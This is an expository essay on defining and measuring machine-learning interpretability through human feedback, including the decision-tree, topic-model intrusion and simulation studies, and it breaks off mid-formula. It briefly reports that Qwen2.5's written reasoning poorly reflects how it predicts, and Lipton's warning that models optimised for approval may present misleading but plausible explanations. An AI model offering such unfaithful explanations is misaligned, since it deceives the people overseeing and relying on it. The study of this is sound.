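# Specifying Interpretability by Human Feedback, and Eliciting Vague Concepts from People

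## What does it mean to specify interpretability by human feedback?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand a model or its outputs for a given purpose. Researchers have not agreed on a definition that a learning algorithm could use. One alternative is to have people define it indirectly through human feedback. A researcher shows them particular models, collects their answers, choices or performance on a task, and uses these responses to train, select or evaluate models. Elicitation is the process of asking a person questions to make their preference or concept available to a system.

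A decision tree is a model that reaches a prediction through a series of questions, where each answer leads either to another question or to a final label. Suppose a mushroom picker has two equally accurate trees for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. One takes at most four questions to reach a label, each about a different feature of the mushroom. The other can take up to seven, but they are all about odour and colour. Most people could choose the more interpretable tree if they saw both, though they might not all choose the same one, and few could state a rule for choosing between another pair of trees.

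In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) trained 500 decision trees on each of three datasets, one of them a collection of 8,000 edible and poisonous mushrooms, and considered only trees above a fixed accuracy. Five hundred trees make 124,750 pairs, which is too many for people to compare. An algorithm therefore has to make most of the choices, using either a formula or a pattern learned from a much smaller number of human answers.

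### From a notion to a selected model

A learning objective is the formula by which an algorithm grades candidate models, and learning is the search for the candidate with the best grade. Accuracy fits into such a formula without trouble, because counting correct predictions already yields a number. For a model that is both accurate and interpretable, Lage and colleagues wrote the objective as

$$\max_{M}\; p(X \mid M)\, p(M)$$

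Here M is a candidate model and X is the data. The likelihood p(X | M) is large when the model fits the data well. The prior p(M), which must be specified before the formula can be used, is the weight given to a model before seeing the data. In this work, it is larger for models that people find more interpretable. When two trees are equally accurate, p(X | M) is the same for both, so the choice between them depends only on p(M).

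A ranking would be enough for the mushroom picker to choose between two equally accurate trees. But if the trees differ in accuracy, the algorithm needs a number for how much easier one is, so that it can decide whether the easier tree is worth two percentage points of error.

Operationalising a notion means replacing it with a procedure that yields a measurement. The easiest procedures use a proxy, a quantity that a computer can calculate from the model, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree (its question points and end points). Proxies can be wrong. Lage and colleagues cite a medical case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones, so an algorithm that minimised length would have produced trees that those doctors liked less.

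The alternative is to turn the notion into an operation, use that operation to collect feedback from people, convert the feedback into a score, and select a model by its score. In the mushroom study, the notion was a tree that people can easily use. For the operation, the researchers gave a person a tree and the features of one case, and measured how long the person took to work out the tree's prediction. How well or how fast people can do this is the model's simulatability. The response times were the feedback, and trees with quicker average responses scored higher. The algorithm selected the accurate tree with the best score it could find. The researchers measured this score directly, but other systems learn it by fitting a second model to people's answers, which predicts how they would judge cases they have not seen.

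Each step can fail even if the others work. How quickly people predict a label may be a poor measure of whether they understand what they need to. The participants may be tired or the wrong people to ask. A score that fits the trees they saw may be wrong for other trees, and even a perfect search will then return the wrong tree.

People can give feedback in several forms, which carry different information. A person can label a tree as interpretable or not, or rate it on a scale from one to seven, which assumes that a five means about the same to everyone. A comparison requires less, since the person only says which of two trees is better. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests experiments that use this forced choice, and others in which people predict a model's output from an explanation and an input. Performance on the prediction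 task is a different kind of evidence, because people can like a model and still mispredict its output. Corrections give the most information, since a person who removes a question from a tree, or swaps one feature for another, changes the model and hints at the reason.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and contestedness

People may answer differently about the same tree because they are careless or because of the word "interpretable". A word can cause this in three ways.

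A word is vague when it has borderline cases, where competent users have no settled answer. The standard example is "tall", since a man of 180 cm is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Another example, from the entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is whether an elevator is a vehicle. People disagree with one another about this and are inconsistent in their own answers. A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, as "bat" has in baseball and in zoology. A concept is contested when people dispute the standard for applying it. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, begins with a contrasting case, in which two people disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or in tempera but share the same idea of what would make it an oil painting. For some concepts people share no such idea, which leads to "endless disputes about their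 proper uses". Fairness is the most important example in computing. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that researchers who seem to disagree about formulas for fairness actually disagree about what fairness is, which is a disagreement about values.

Ambiguity and vagueness need different remedies. If one person takes "interpretable" to mean that she can predict the model's output and another takes it to mean that each of the model's parts makes sense to him, the researcher can resolve the ambiguity by asking which sense each person means. Asking does not settle the borderline cases of a vague term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness*, a speaker can declare that by "child" she meant a young person and not somebody's offspring, and stay within ordinary usage, but she cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just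 by intending it. That would be a stipulation. On the entry's account, we should judge stipulations by their simplicity, their usefulness and how much of the old usage they preserve, because there is no truth about the borderline for them to match.

For interpretability, this means that when a score ranks two borderline trees, the ranking is partly invented. Epistemicists would disagree. They hold that even "tall" has a sharp boundary and that we just don't know where it lies. If they are right, gathering more and better answers would at least be an attempt to find a fact. According to the same encyclopedia entry, most philosophers find epistemicism very hard to believe.

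A vague concept can still be measured. One model in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the threshold for "tall" as normally distributed, with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 180 cm then has a 50 per cent probability of counting as tall, and a man of 185 cm about 84 per cent. The probability rises smoothly with height, without a sharp cutoff, and an algorithm can use it. "Interpretable" is harder to measure than "tall", which depends only on height. Whether a tree is interpretable might depend on its length, the number of features it uses and how familiar they are, and the word doesn't specify which of these count or how much. The encyclopedia makes the same point about "intelligent".

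Contestedness is the hardest of the three to resolve, because better wording will not end a dispute about standards. Jacobs and Wallach recommend that anyone measuring a contested concept state which understanding of it they are using. It is doubtful that interpretability is contested in Gallie's full sense. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, points out that not every disputed concept qualifies. Many disputes about interpretability seem likely to end once both sides specify who has to understand the model and for what purpose. Some would remain, such as one between a bank that wants its loan officers to follow a model quickly and an applicant who wants grounds for an appeal.

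### Reliability, validity and chance agreement

Two properties decide whether feedback is any use as a measurement. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement when someone repeats it or when someone else makes it. Validity is whether the measurement captures the notion it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach introduce the idea of error with a person's height. Each reading is the true height plus an error,

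$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings closes in on h. Scatter of this kind is a problem of reliability, and more data will cure it. If every reading includes the person's shoes, the average settles on the wrong height however many readings there are. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 paper on the use of language models as judges, draws the line in the same place: *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) assigns random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

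Both failures have caused harm in practice. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness. No teacher changes that much in a year, so the score was unreliable. They also describe models that American hospitals used to find the patients with the greatest need for extra care. The hospitals used the models' predictions of what a patient's care would cost as a measure of need, which would be wrong even if the predictions were perfectly repeatable. Black patients had incurred different costs from white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care, and in one such model only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black.

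Validity is the much harder property to establish for interpretability. Researchers often check a new measure by testing whether it correlates with an established one, but interpretability has no established measure. They can still test whether a score predicts an effect that understanding should have, such as users catching more of a model's mistakes. They also need to define what they are measuring before they start. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, argues that a concept needs a clear definition, for a stated purpose and context, before anyone can validate an instrument against it. It also reports a review of AI benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition or none.

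Reliability is easier to quantify. When two people sort the same trees, the obvious figure is the share on which they agree, but that figure flatters them, because two people who answered at random would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share to expect by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

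*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. One calls 6 abnormal and the other calls 9 abnormal. They agree on 17, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. By chance, both would say "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 and both would say "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55, for a total of 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69.

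Now suppose two people judge 200 decision trees, each calls 180 of them interpretable, and they agree on 170. The raw agreement is again 85 per cent. But because each calls 90 per cent of the trees interpretable, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Chance therefore accounts for almost all of their agreement, and kappa falls to about 0.17.

A low kappa can result from raters being careless, using "interpretable" in different senses, or holding to different standards. Asking the same people again helps to distinguish these causes. Someone who reverses her own verdict on a close pair is probably facing a borderline case, while two people who each give the same verdicts again and still disagree probably differ over the meaning or the standard. A high kappa doesn't establish validity either. Programmers could all agree that the shorter tree is more interpretable,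 but their agreement wouldn't help the doctors who preferred the longer one.

### "You'll know it when you see it"

Doshi-Velez and Kim surveyed the field in 2017 and found that researchers justified claims of interpretability in two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared that a class of models, such as rule lists or models with few active features, was interpretable and then optimised within that class. They wrote that both practices rest on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it."

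They saw some value in this, because the judgements were reasonable and had face validity, meaning that the results look plausible, here to the people whose understanding is at stake. But recognition gave no way to tell whether all decision trees are equally interpretable, how a model that uses few features compares with one that relies on a few typical examples, or whether a doctor at a bedside and a scientist with a week to spare need the same thing.

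Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the demand for interpretability to goals that nobody can write down completely. No engineer can list every situation in which a self-driving car must behave safely, and a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode in full, so people ask to see a model's reasoning and judge it for themselves. This makes interpretability an awkward fallback, because it is also hard to specify.

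Although the field has grown a great deal since 2017, *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) still describes the evaluation of interpretability as inherently subjective and finds no universal consensus on how to measure it. The survey notes that user studies are often considered the gold standard, but that they are expensive, prone to bias and hard to compare. People seem able to recognise a model they understand, at least much of the time. The open problem is whether a procedure can turn that recognition into a dependable specification. Such a specification would give similar results when different people answer or the same people answer on another day, track understanding and not merely liking, and still hold for the thousands of models no person will ever look at.

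## Why has interpretability no agreed definition?

Machine learning papers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, concluded that the word refers to several concepts. He considered two explanations for the missing definition. Either everyone agrees on the meaning and nobody has written it down, or the word has no settled meaning and claims that use it only sound scientific. To decide, he compared what researchers wanted from interpretability: trust, clues about causes, models that still work in new settings, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair decisions. He also compared the properties they thought would make a model interpretable. Both the goals and the properties varied from paper to paper and sometimes conflicted.

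### Four properties under one name

Three of Lipton's properties are kinds of transparency, which means understanding how a model works. A model is simulatable, in his strict sense, if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one question in a decision tree might be whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A model is algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure that trained it. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, people can prove that training will reach a single solution, but they cannot guarantee this for a deep neural network.

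A model has the remaining property, post-hoc interpretability, if people can learn something useful about its predictions afterwards, even if the model isn't transparent. They might learn this from a one-sentence explanation, a map of the pixels that mattered most, or a similar earlier case.

Two models can rank in opposite orders on these properties. A linear model is more algorithmically transparent than a deep network that diagnoses patients equally well. But Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match deep networks. Such a feature might be the logarithm of a ratio between two averaged blood readings, whereas the network can use the readings themselves. The network is then more decomposable, because its inputs mean more to a doctor. This slightly overstates the network's advantage, since Lipton's definition of decomposability also covers parameters,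 and the weights inside a deep network mean nothing to a doctor.

Simulatability could depend either on the size of a model or on the work needed for one prediction, and these two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. A decision tree with ten questions on the way to every label, and a different question at each branching, contains 1,023 questions. Another tree is a single chain of 30 questions, where each answer leads either to a label or to the next question. A person could read the whole chain on one page but might need 30 steps to classify a case, while the larger tree never takes more than ten. Which tree is easier to simulate depends on whether the person wants to understand the whole model or follow one decision.

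A definition of interpretability that requires transparency would exclude people. Lipton notes that human decision-makers have none of the three kinds of transparency. They are interpretable only because they can explain their decisions afterwards, and the process behind the explanation may differ from the process behind the decision. The same can happen in machines. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, described the strategy. Such explanations can be plausible (convincing to people) without being faithful (accurate about what the model does).

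Ten years later, researchers still disagree about how interpretability relates to explainability. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions. Some researchers think that an interpretable model can explain its outputs by default. Others think that every explainable model is interpretable, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. A third group uses the two words interchangeably.

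### Could researchers do without the word?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin worries that interpretability research has strayed from the needs of real problems. In *Against Interpretability* (2019), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretable", applied to algorithms, is so imprecise that nobody can tell whether a given technical property captures it. She also argues that people usually want interpretability for some further end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. A lender worried about discrimination could compare how a model treats different groups of applicants without understanding how the model works. Krishnan thinks researchers who treat the lack of interpretability as the problem have mistaken one possible solution for the problem itself, and will overlook other solutions. She recommends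 discussing the ends directly where possible.

Grote makes a similar argument about medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He sees opacity as a problem insofar as it could undermine two purposes: ensuring that a model generalises and improving the decisions clinicians make with it. Lipton's analysis also supports Krishnan on at least one purpose, trust. If trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, a model that is accurate enough should be trusted without having to be interpretable.

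The best reply to Krishnan is that people can't always state their purposes precisely enough to test for them. Lipton, like Doshi-Velez and Kim, thinks that interpretations serve aims we "struggle to model formally". He gives the example of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The data supported this, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it. A test on past patients would not have revealed the danger, and a test designed to find it would have required someone to think of asthma first. Someone who could read how the model treated each condition might have noticed the problem without knowing what to look for.

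Krishnan could answer that finding unexpected problems is another purpose researchers can name. That seems right, but a purpose this open-ended is about as hard to measure as interpretability itself. Her argument is strongest when someone has a specific aim they can test. It also gives anyone who still wants to define interpretability a good reason to include the purpose in the definition.

### Definitions by symmetry

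Two papers from 2026 use the mathematical idea of symmetry to attempt a definition exact enough to test. A symmetry is a change that leaves some property of a thing the same. For example, replacing z with −z does not change the value of |z|. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proposes four symmetries and defines a model as interpretable for a given user if it satisfies all four.

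Inference equivariance requires that the user can predict the model's outputs. Let f be the model, f_h the user's mental model of it, and τ a translation of inputs and outputs into terms that the user understands. The requirement is

$$\tau_Y\big(f(x)\big) = f_h\big(\tau_X(x)\big) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

In words, translating the model's answer must give the same result as translating the input and letting the user predict the answer. This is an exact version of simulatability, but nobody could check it directly for most models, because a complete check would have to cover every possible input. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

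Information invariance reduces the size of this check. The model must compress its input X into a summary Z that keeps everything relevant to the prediction Y and discards the rest. Formally, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, which means that someone who knows Z learns nothing more about Y from X. If ten yes-or-no features were a sufficient summary of the images, the check would need only 1,024 cases.

Concept-closure invariance requires a sound translation between a model's variables and the user's concepts. "Noir" is a sound translation of "black" because the two words apply to the same objects. Likewise, a variable called "red" must apply to the things that the user calls red. Even a short decision tree fails this requirement if its questions are about individual pixels, because people don't think about images in terms of pixels.

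Structural invariance requires that the model belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is probably "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who can reason only with weighted sums cannot reproduce this model, because any weights that give a high score when either input is on alone, and a low score when neither is on, also give a high score when both are on. A researcher who knows how to add a correction for that last case can reproduce it. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

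*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) turns the approach into a procedure. A researcher states premises about what a particular user needs, derives symmetries from them, and converts each symmetry into a quantity that equals zero when the symmetry holds. The researcher can then train the model to minimise these quantities, or design it so that they are always zero. The worked example uses three symmetries for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited capacity for reasoning.

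One of the three concerns the meaning of concepts. If enlarging an apple raises the user's score for "size", it must also raise the model's score. The amount does not matter, only the direction. Another requires predictions to depend on nothing except the shared concepts. If c(z) stands for the concept scores of an input z, then f(z) must equal f(z′) whenever c(z) equals c(z′). Turning an apple upside down changes neither its size nor its roundness, so it must not change the prediction. The remaining symmetry restricts how the model combines concepts. For a user who can reason about straight-line relationships, the condition is

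$$f(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(c+\delta) + f(c-\delta)\big]$$

Every straight line satisfies this. For the curve f(c) = c², the right-hand side is c² + δ², so the curve fails by δ².

The procedure has produced some useful measurements. Barbiero and colleagues tested whether the predictions of Qwen2.5, a language model, depended on its written step-by-step reasoning. The scores were consistently above 0.8 on a scale where 0 means complete dependence and 1 means none, so the written reasoning was a poor guide to how the model reached its predictions. They also had three vision-language models rank images by how red they were. The rankings often differed from the true order, and for two of the models, swapping the images' positions could change the answer.

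Their claim that a model can be interpretable without any loss of performance needs more caution. A language model that predicted text from concepts alone had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a component that could use other information closed most of the gap, but the combined model's predictions then depend on more than the shared concepts. Only the concept-based part, which one can isolate by switching off the added component, fully satisfies the dependence condition.

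Barbiero and colleagues attribute to Murphy (2023) the view that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will, because it depends on the user and the task. Both papers offer an answer to this view. *Actionable Interpretability* makes the user a variable. "Taller than h" has one meaning even though its truth depends on who h is, and "interpretable for h" could work the same way. The Standard Interpretable Model also allows the premises to vary, which Barbiero and colleagues compare to changing Euclid's postulates to get a different but consistent geometry. They argue that once a researcher has chosen the premises, a model's degree of interpretability is objective and can be determined by analysis or computation, without a user study. They leave open whether their list of symmetries is complete.

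### Where human judgement returns

Making the user a variable answers the logical objection, but someone still has to supply its value. *Actionable Interpretability* describes the user's possible mental models by structural properties that are "assumed to be given". In practice, a researcher would have to ask or test this particular loan officer to find out whether the officer can reason about thresholds, or about two interacting factors.

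The meaning of each concept also comes from people. To match a user's meaning of "round", the Standard Interpretable Model starts from examples that a person has scored for roundness and uses only their order. This suits a vague word, because someone who cannot say whether a potato is round may still be sure that an orange is rounder. But it assumes that the person's order is stable. If they rank two potatoes one way today and the other way tomorrow, there is no correct order for the model to preserve.

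The experiments with language models show what can go wrong when nobody tests whether users can follow a model. All the concept-based models in the comparison count as satisfying the condition on combining concepts, because the step from concepts to text is linear. Yet they use 623 concepts to choose among 2,000 tokens (pieces of text), which takes more than 1.2 million weights if each pairing has one. Barbiero and colleagues themselves write that no human could meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions, and they find 500 concepts hard to inspect in another model. Linearity is therefore a poor stand-in for what a person with limited time can follow. Limiting the number of concepts as well would fix the definition, but only experiments with people could show what the limit should be.

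Barbiero and colleagues accept part of this. They say that user studies should assess the choice of premises and could refute a claim that people can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Their disagreement with those who define interpretability through people is therefore mostly about how much remains to be measured once the premises are chosen.

### Definitions relative to an audience

Other authors define interpretability in terms of the user and do not try to formalise the rest. Zhong defines it as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, such as a model or an account of it. What counts as meaningful depends on the observer's task and background knowledge. He says that this is a working definition, not a measurement scale, and that researchers must separately observe whether a person has understood an explanation.

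Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, also call interpretability user-defined, but they define its scope differently. For them, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns how that structure connects with what scientists already know. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant, because the form of the equation is the same. They hold that a model must be at least partly interpretable to be explainable, but that many interpretable models are not explainable. For example, a physicist might inspect what activates one layer of an image-recognition network and still be unable to connect it with anything physically meaningful. Lipton would call a picture of those activations a post-hoc explanation, whereas for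 Gambhir and colleagues it provides some interpretability but no explainability.

Definitions like these can fit any audience, but they don't give an algorithm a number to optimise. One way to get a number draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that no single property is common to everything we call a game, although people use the word without difficulty. If "interpretable" is similar, no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will define it, and researchers should study how people apply the word. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, cite Wittgenstein when they measure human judgement instead of asking whether a feature is interpretable.

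Specifying interpretability by human feedback has a modest version and a radical one. The modest version treats people's judgements as fallible evidence about whether they understand a model. The radical version holds that a model is interpretable if people judge it to be, and that nothing further could show them wrong. That would guarantee validity by definition, but Lipton warns that an algorithm optimised to satisfy subjective demands may learn to present misleading but plausible explanations. On the radical version, such an explanation would be a complete success if it fooled everyone. The modest version is more credible, and it gives more weight to feedback that can reveal a mistake, such as performance on a prediction task, than to people's reports that they understand.

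### Carnap's explication and its four tests

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defined explication as the transformation of "an inexact, prescientific concept" into a new exact one (quoted in De Benedetto, 2023). One replaces the old concept without claiming to discover what it had meant all along. Before replacing it, one should make it as clear as possible with informal explanations and examples. Lipton's separation of the four properties is work of this kind.

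Carnap then assesses the replacement by four criteria: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, similarity ensures that the new concept has not missed the relevant one, and the other three ensure that the change is an improvement. The two concepts can still cover different cases. People once called whales fish, and zoologists did better with a concept that excludes them, because it supports more general statements about animals. Carnap calls this fruitfulness, which is a matter of degree. Simplicity matters only when candidates do equally well on the other three criteria.

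One formal definition of interpretability is the Standard Interpretable Model for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited capacity for reasoning. The mushroom study by Lage and colleagues implies a definition based on human feedback, in which one tree is more interpretable than another if people, on average, work out its predictions faster.

Both definitions fall short on similarity. In Barbiero and colleagues' comparison of existing methods, linear models and decision trees satisfy none of the three symmetries, though they are the usual examples of interpretable models. They fail because nothing guarantees that their inputs are concepts the user shares. This verdict is sensible for a tree that uses pixels, but it is a technicality for a mushroom picker whose tree uses odour and colour. The response-time definition has the opposite weakness, because it captures simulatability but ignores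 decomposability. If someone renamed a tree's features A to G, people could probably follow it just as quickly while having no idea what it was about.

The formal definition is more exact, since it gives any model a score once its premises are in place, although the human rankings it uses may be vague. A time in seconds is also exact, but it means little unless the definition also specifies who the people are, how they see the tree and how many errors they may make.

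Fruitfulness is harder to judge. The formal definition has already led to new model designs and exposed faults in very different systems. But its main experiments measure how well models predict text, how accurately they recognise concepts and what happens when someone changes a concept, not whether people understand the resulting models any better. Response time measures something people can do, and it can overturn an assumption, for example when people turn out to be slower with a shorter tree. However, it applies only to models small enough to work through by hand, which rules out large language models. Response time is also much simpler than the formal definition, but Carnap would not let simplicity decide between two definitions that differ so much on the other criteria.

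The two definitions have different strengths, so researchers could combine them. They could use people's answers to establish which concepts and kinds of function a group of users can understand, then use formal conditions to check the many models that nobody will look at. This would work only to the extent that the answers also apply to new models and users.

Carnap also allowed that some psychological concepts may have no adequate numerical replacement, and that a comparative concept may then be more fruitful. Interpretability could be such a concept. We can choose between two equally accurate decision trees by judging which is more interpretable for a particular person and task, without a universal scale. This does require people to order models consistently, and experiments can test whether they do.

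## How is interpretability measured with people?

To test whether people understand a model, a researcher has to choose the people, the task they will do with the model and how to score it. A model that succeeds under one set of choices can fail under another. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort these experiments into three levels by how closely they resemble the model's eventual use.

### Three levels of evaluation

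In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. If a decision tree is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to make diagnoses and the researcher counts their mistakes. Because doctors' time is expensive, they may do only part of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well doctors do when another person supplies the explanation. This kind of evaluation assumes only that the doctors and cases in the experiment resemble those the tree will later be used with. However, it may not show why the tree helped, because doctors who copy an accurate tree's answers will also make fewer mistakes.

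In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified version of the real task. They are often laypeople recruited online, which makes large experiments affordable. This level suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. It assumes that the simplified task keeps whatever made the real one hard. For example, working out a decision tree's prediction from its questions is a good substitute for diagnosis only if doctors need to follow the tree to use it well.

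Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher calculates a proxy, such as a node count, and assumes someone has already shown that the proxy reflects how well people understand a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best for types of model that experiments with people have validated. They also allow it for immature methods and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical.

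Using a node count to measure interpretability may therefore depend on two assumptions, that the count predicts how well people do on a simplified task and that the simplified task predicts how well doctors do at work. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing such assumptions with a large table. Each row would be a real task, each column would be a method, and each cell would record how well the method worked on the task, for example how much a tree fewer than four levels deep helped doctors find pneumonia in patients under 30. Patterns in the table might show which tasks have similar needs. But every cell requires its own experiment with real users, and most well-known studies have used simplified tasks instead.

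### Spotting the intruder

An early example comes from topic models, which find themes in a collection of documents without being given the themes in advance. A topic is a list of words with probabilities, and the model describes each document as a mixture of topics. Researchers used to grade these models by how well they predicted the words in unseen documents, then print a few sensible-looking topics as evidence that the themes meant something. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) used two tasks to test that assumption.

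In word intrusion, the researchers pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words. They add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so that it doesn't stand out by being rare. They shuffle the six words and ask people which one doesn't belong. Most people quickly find "apple" among dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. If the topic has no theme, people can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. The topic's score, called model precision, is the share of people who choose the intruder.

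Topic intrusion tests whether the model has assigned sensible topics to a document. A person reads the title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three are the document's main topics according to the model, and the other is an intruder that the model considers improbable for this document. The score takes account of how badly the person and the model disagree:

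$$\text{TLO} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(\log \theta_{\text{intruder}} - \log \theta_{s}\big)$$

Here S is the number of people, θ_intruder is the share of the document that the model assigns to the intruder topic, and θ_s is the share it assigns to the topic that person s chose. A correct answer scores 0. If the model assigns 1 per cent of the document to the intruder topic and the person picks a topic with 20 per cent, the answer scores log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.

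Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight online workers did each batch of ten tasks, for 7 to 15 cents a batch. The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more than others, was generally the best at predicting unseen text but did worst on both human tasks. Models that predicted better tended to get lower human scores, so researchers who had chosen models by their predictions had often chosen less coherent topics.

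One topic contained the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. Their answers counted as wrong, and the low score correctly reflected a flaw in the topic. But the test can be unfair to a model. Chang and colleagues suggest that the correlated topic model may have scored lower because an intruder could come from a closely related topic, which would make it hard to spot even if both topics made sense.

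### Predicting what a model will do

Doshi-Velez and Kim regard word intrusion as a form of forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output. In the usual version, a person sees an input and an explanation, predicts the model's answer, and scores a point if the prediction matches, even if the model is wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses forward simulation with graphs of measurements over time. A heat map marks the moments on which a simulated AI based its classification, and participants predict whether it chose class A or class B. They see the AI's answer after each prediction during training but not during the test, so the test score reflects what they have learned.

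Counterfactual simulation requires people to know which changes to a case would change the model's answer. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compared explanation styles with 340 participants, who first predicted the AI's answer in 40 cases. They then tried to change one attribute of a case so that the AI would give a different answer. The AI gave each of its two answers in half of the cases, so nobody could score well by always predicting the same one.

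Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used simulation to find out which kinds of complexity slow people down. Their models were decision sets, which are lists of rules such as "if rainy and grumpy, then dairy or vegetables". Participants used the rules to recommend meals or medicines to aliens. The study used aliens because a person who knows about real patients could guess a medical model's answer without reading its rules. Participants also checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether changing one fact about the alien would change the recommendation.

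The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one kind of complexity at a time. They changed the number and length of the lines, how often a condition appeared, and the number of what they called cognitive chunks, which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. The rules either define a name for a chunk and reuse it, or spell out the chunk's conditions each time.

Each extra chunk added about six seconds to the time a correct answer took, so going from one chunk to five added more than 20 seconds. Going from two lines to ten added roughly ten seconds, and the effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating a condition added a few seconds at most, and the effect was not significant in either setting. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination than when they gave it a name. Lage and colleagues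 had expected the opposite, and they suggest that names may make the rules harder to scan because the reader has to look in two places.

The order of these effects was similar for meals and medicines and across the three tasks, which makes it more likely to hold elsewhere. But the analysis included only 367 of the 900 people who started the experiments. Most of the others were excluded because they failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already use such rules. None of the changes in complexity significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because participants were willing to take longer to get the answer right.

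### Does a model people can predict help them decide?

Being able to predict a model is useful mainly if it helps people rely on the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. For each apartment in the main comparisons, all four versions predicted the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

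The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others guessed what a model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. As expected, people who saw the two-feature model's formula were best at predicting the model. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped, since people's adjustments made their estimates worse on average.

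The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and didn't use the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

For the third experiment, the researchers asked people to price every apartment before they saw any model. They measured how far people then moved towards the model's prediction, using a quantity called weight of advice:

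$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

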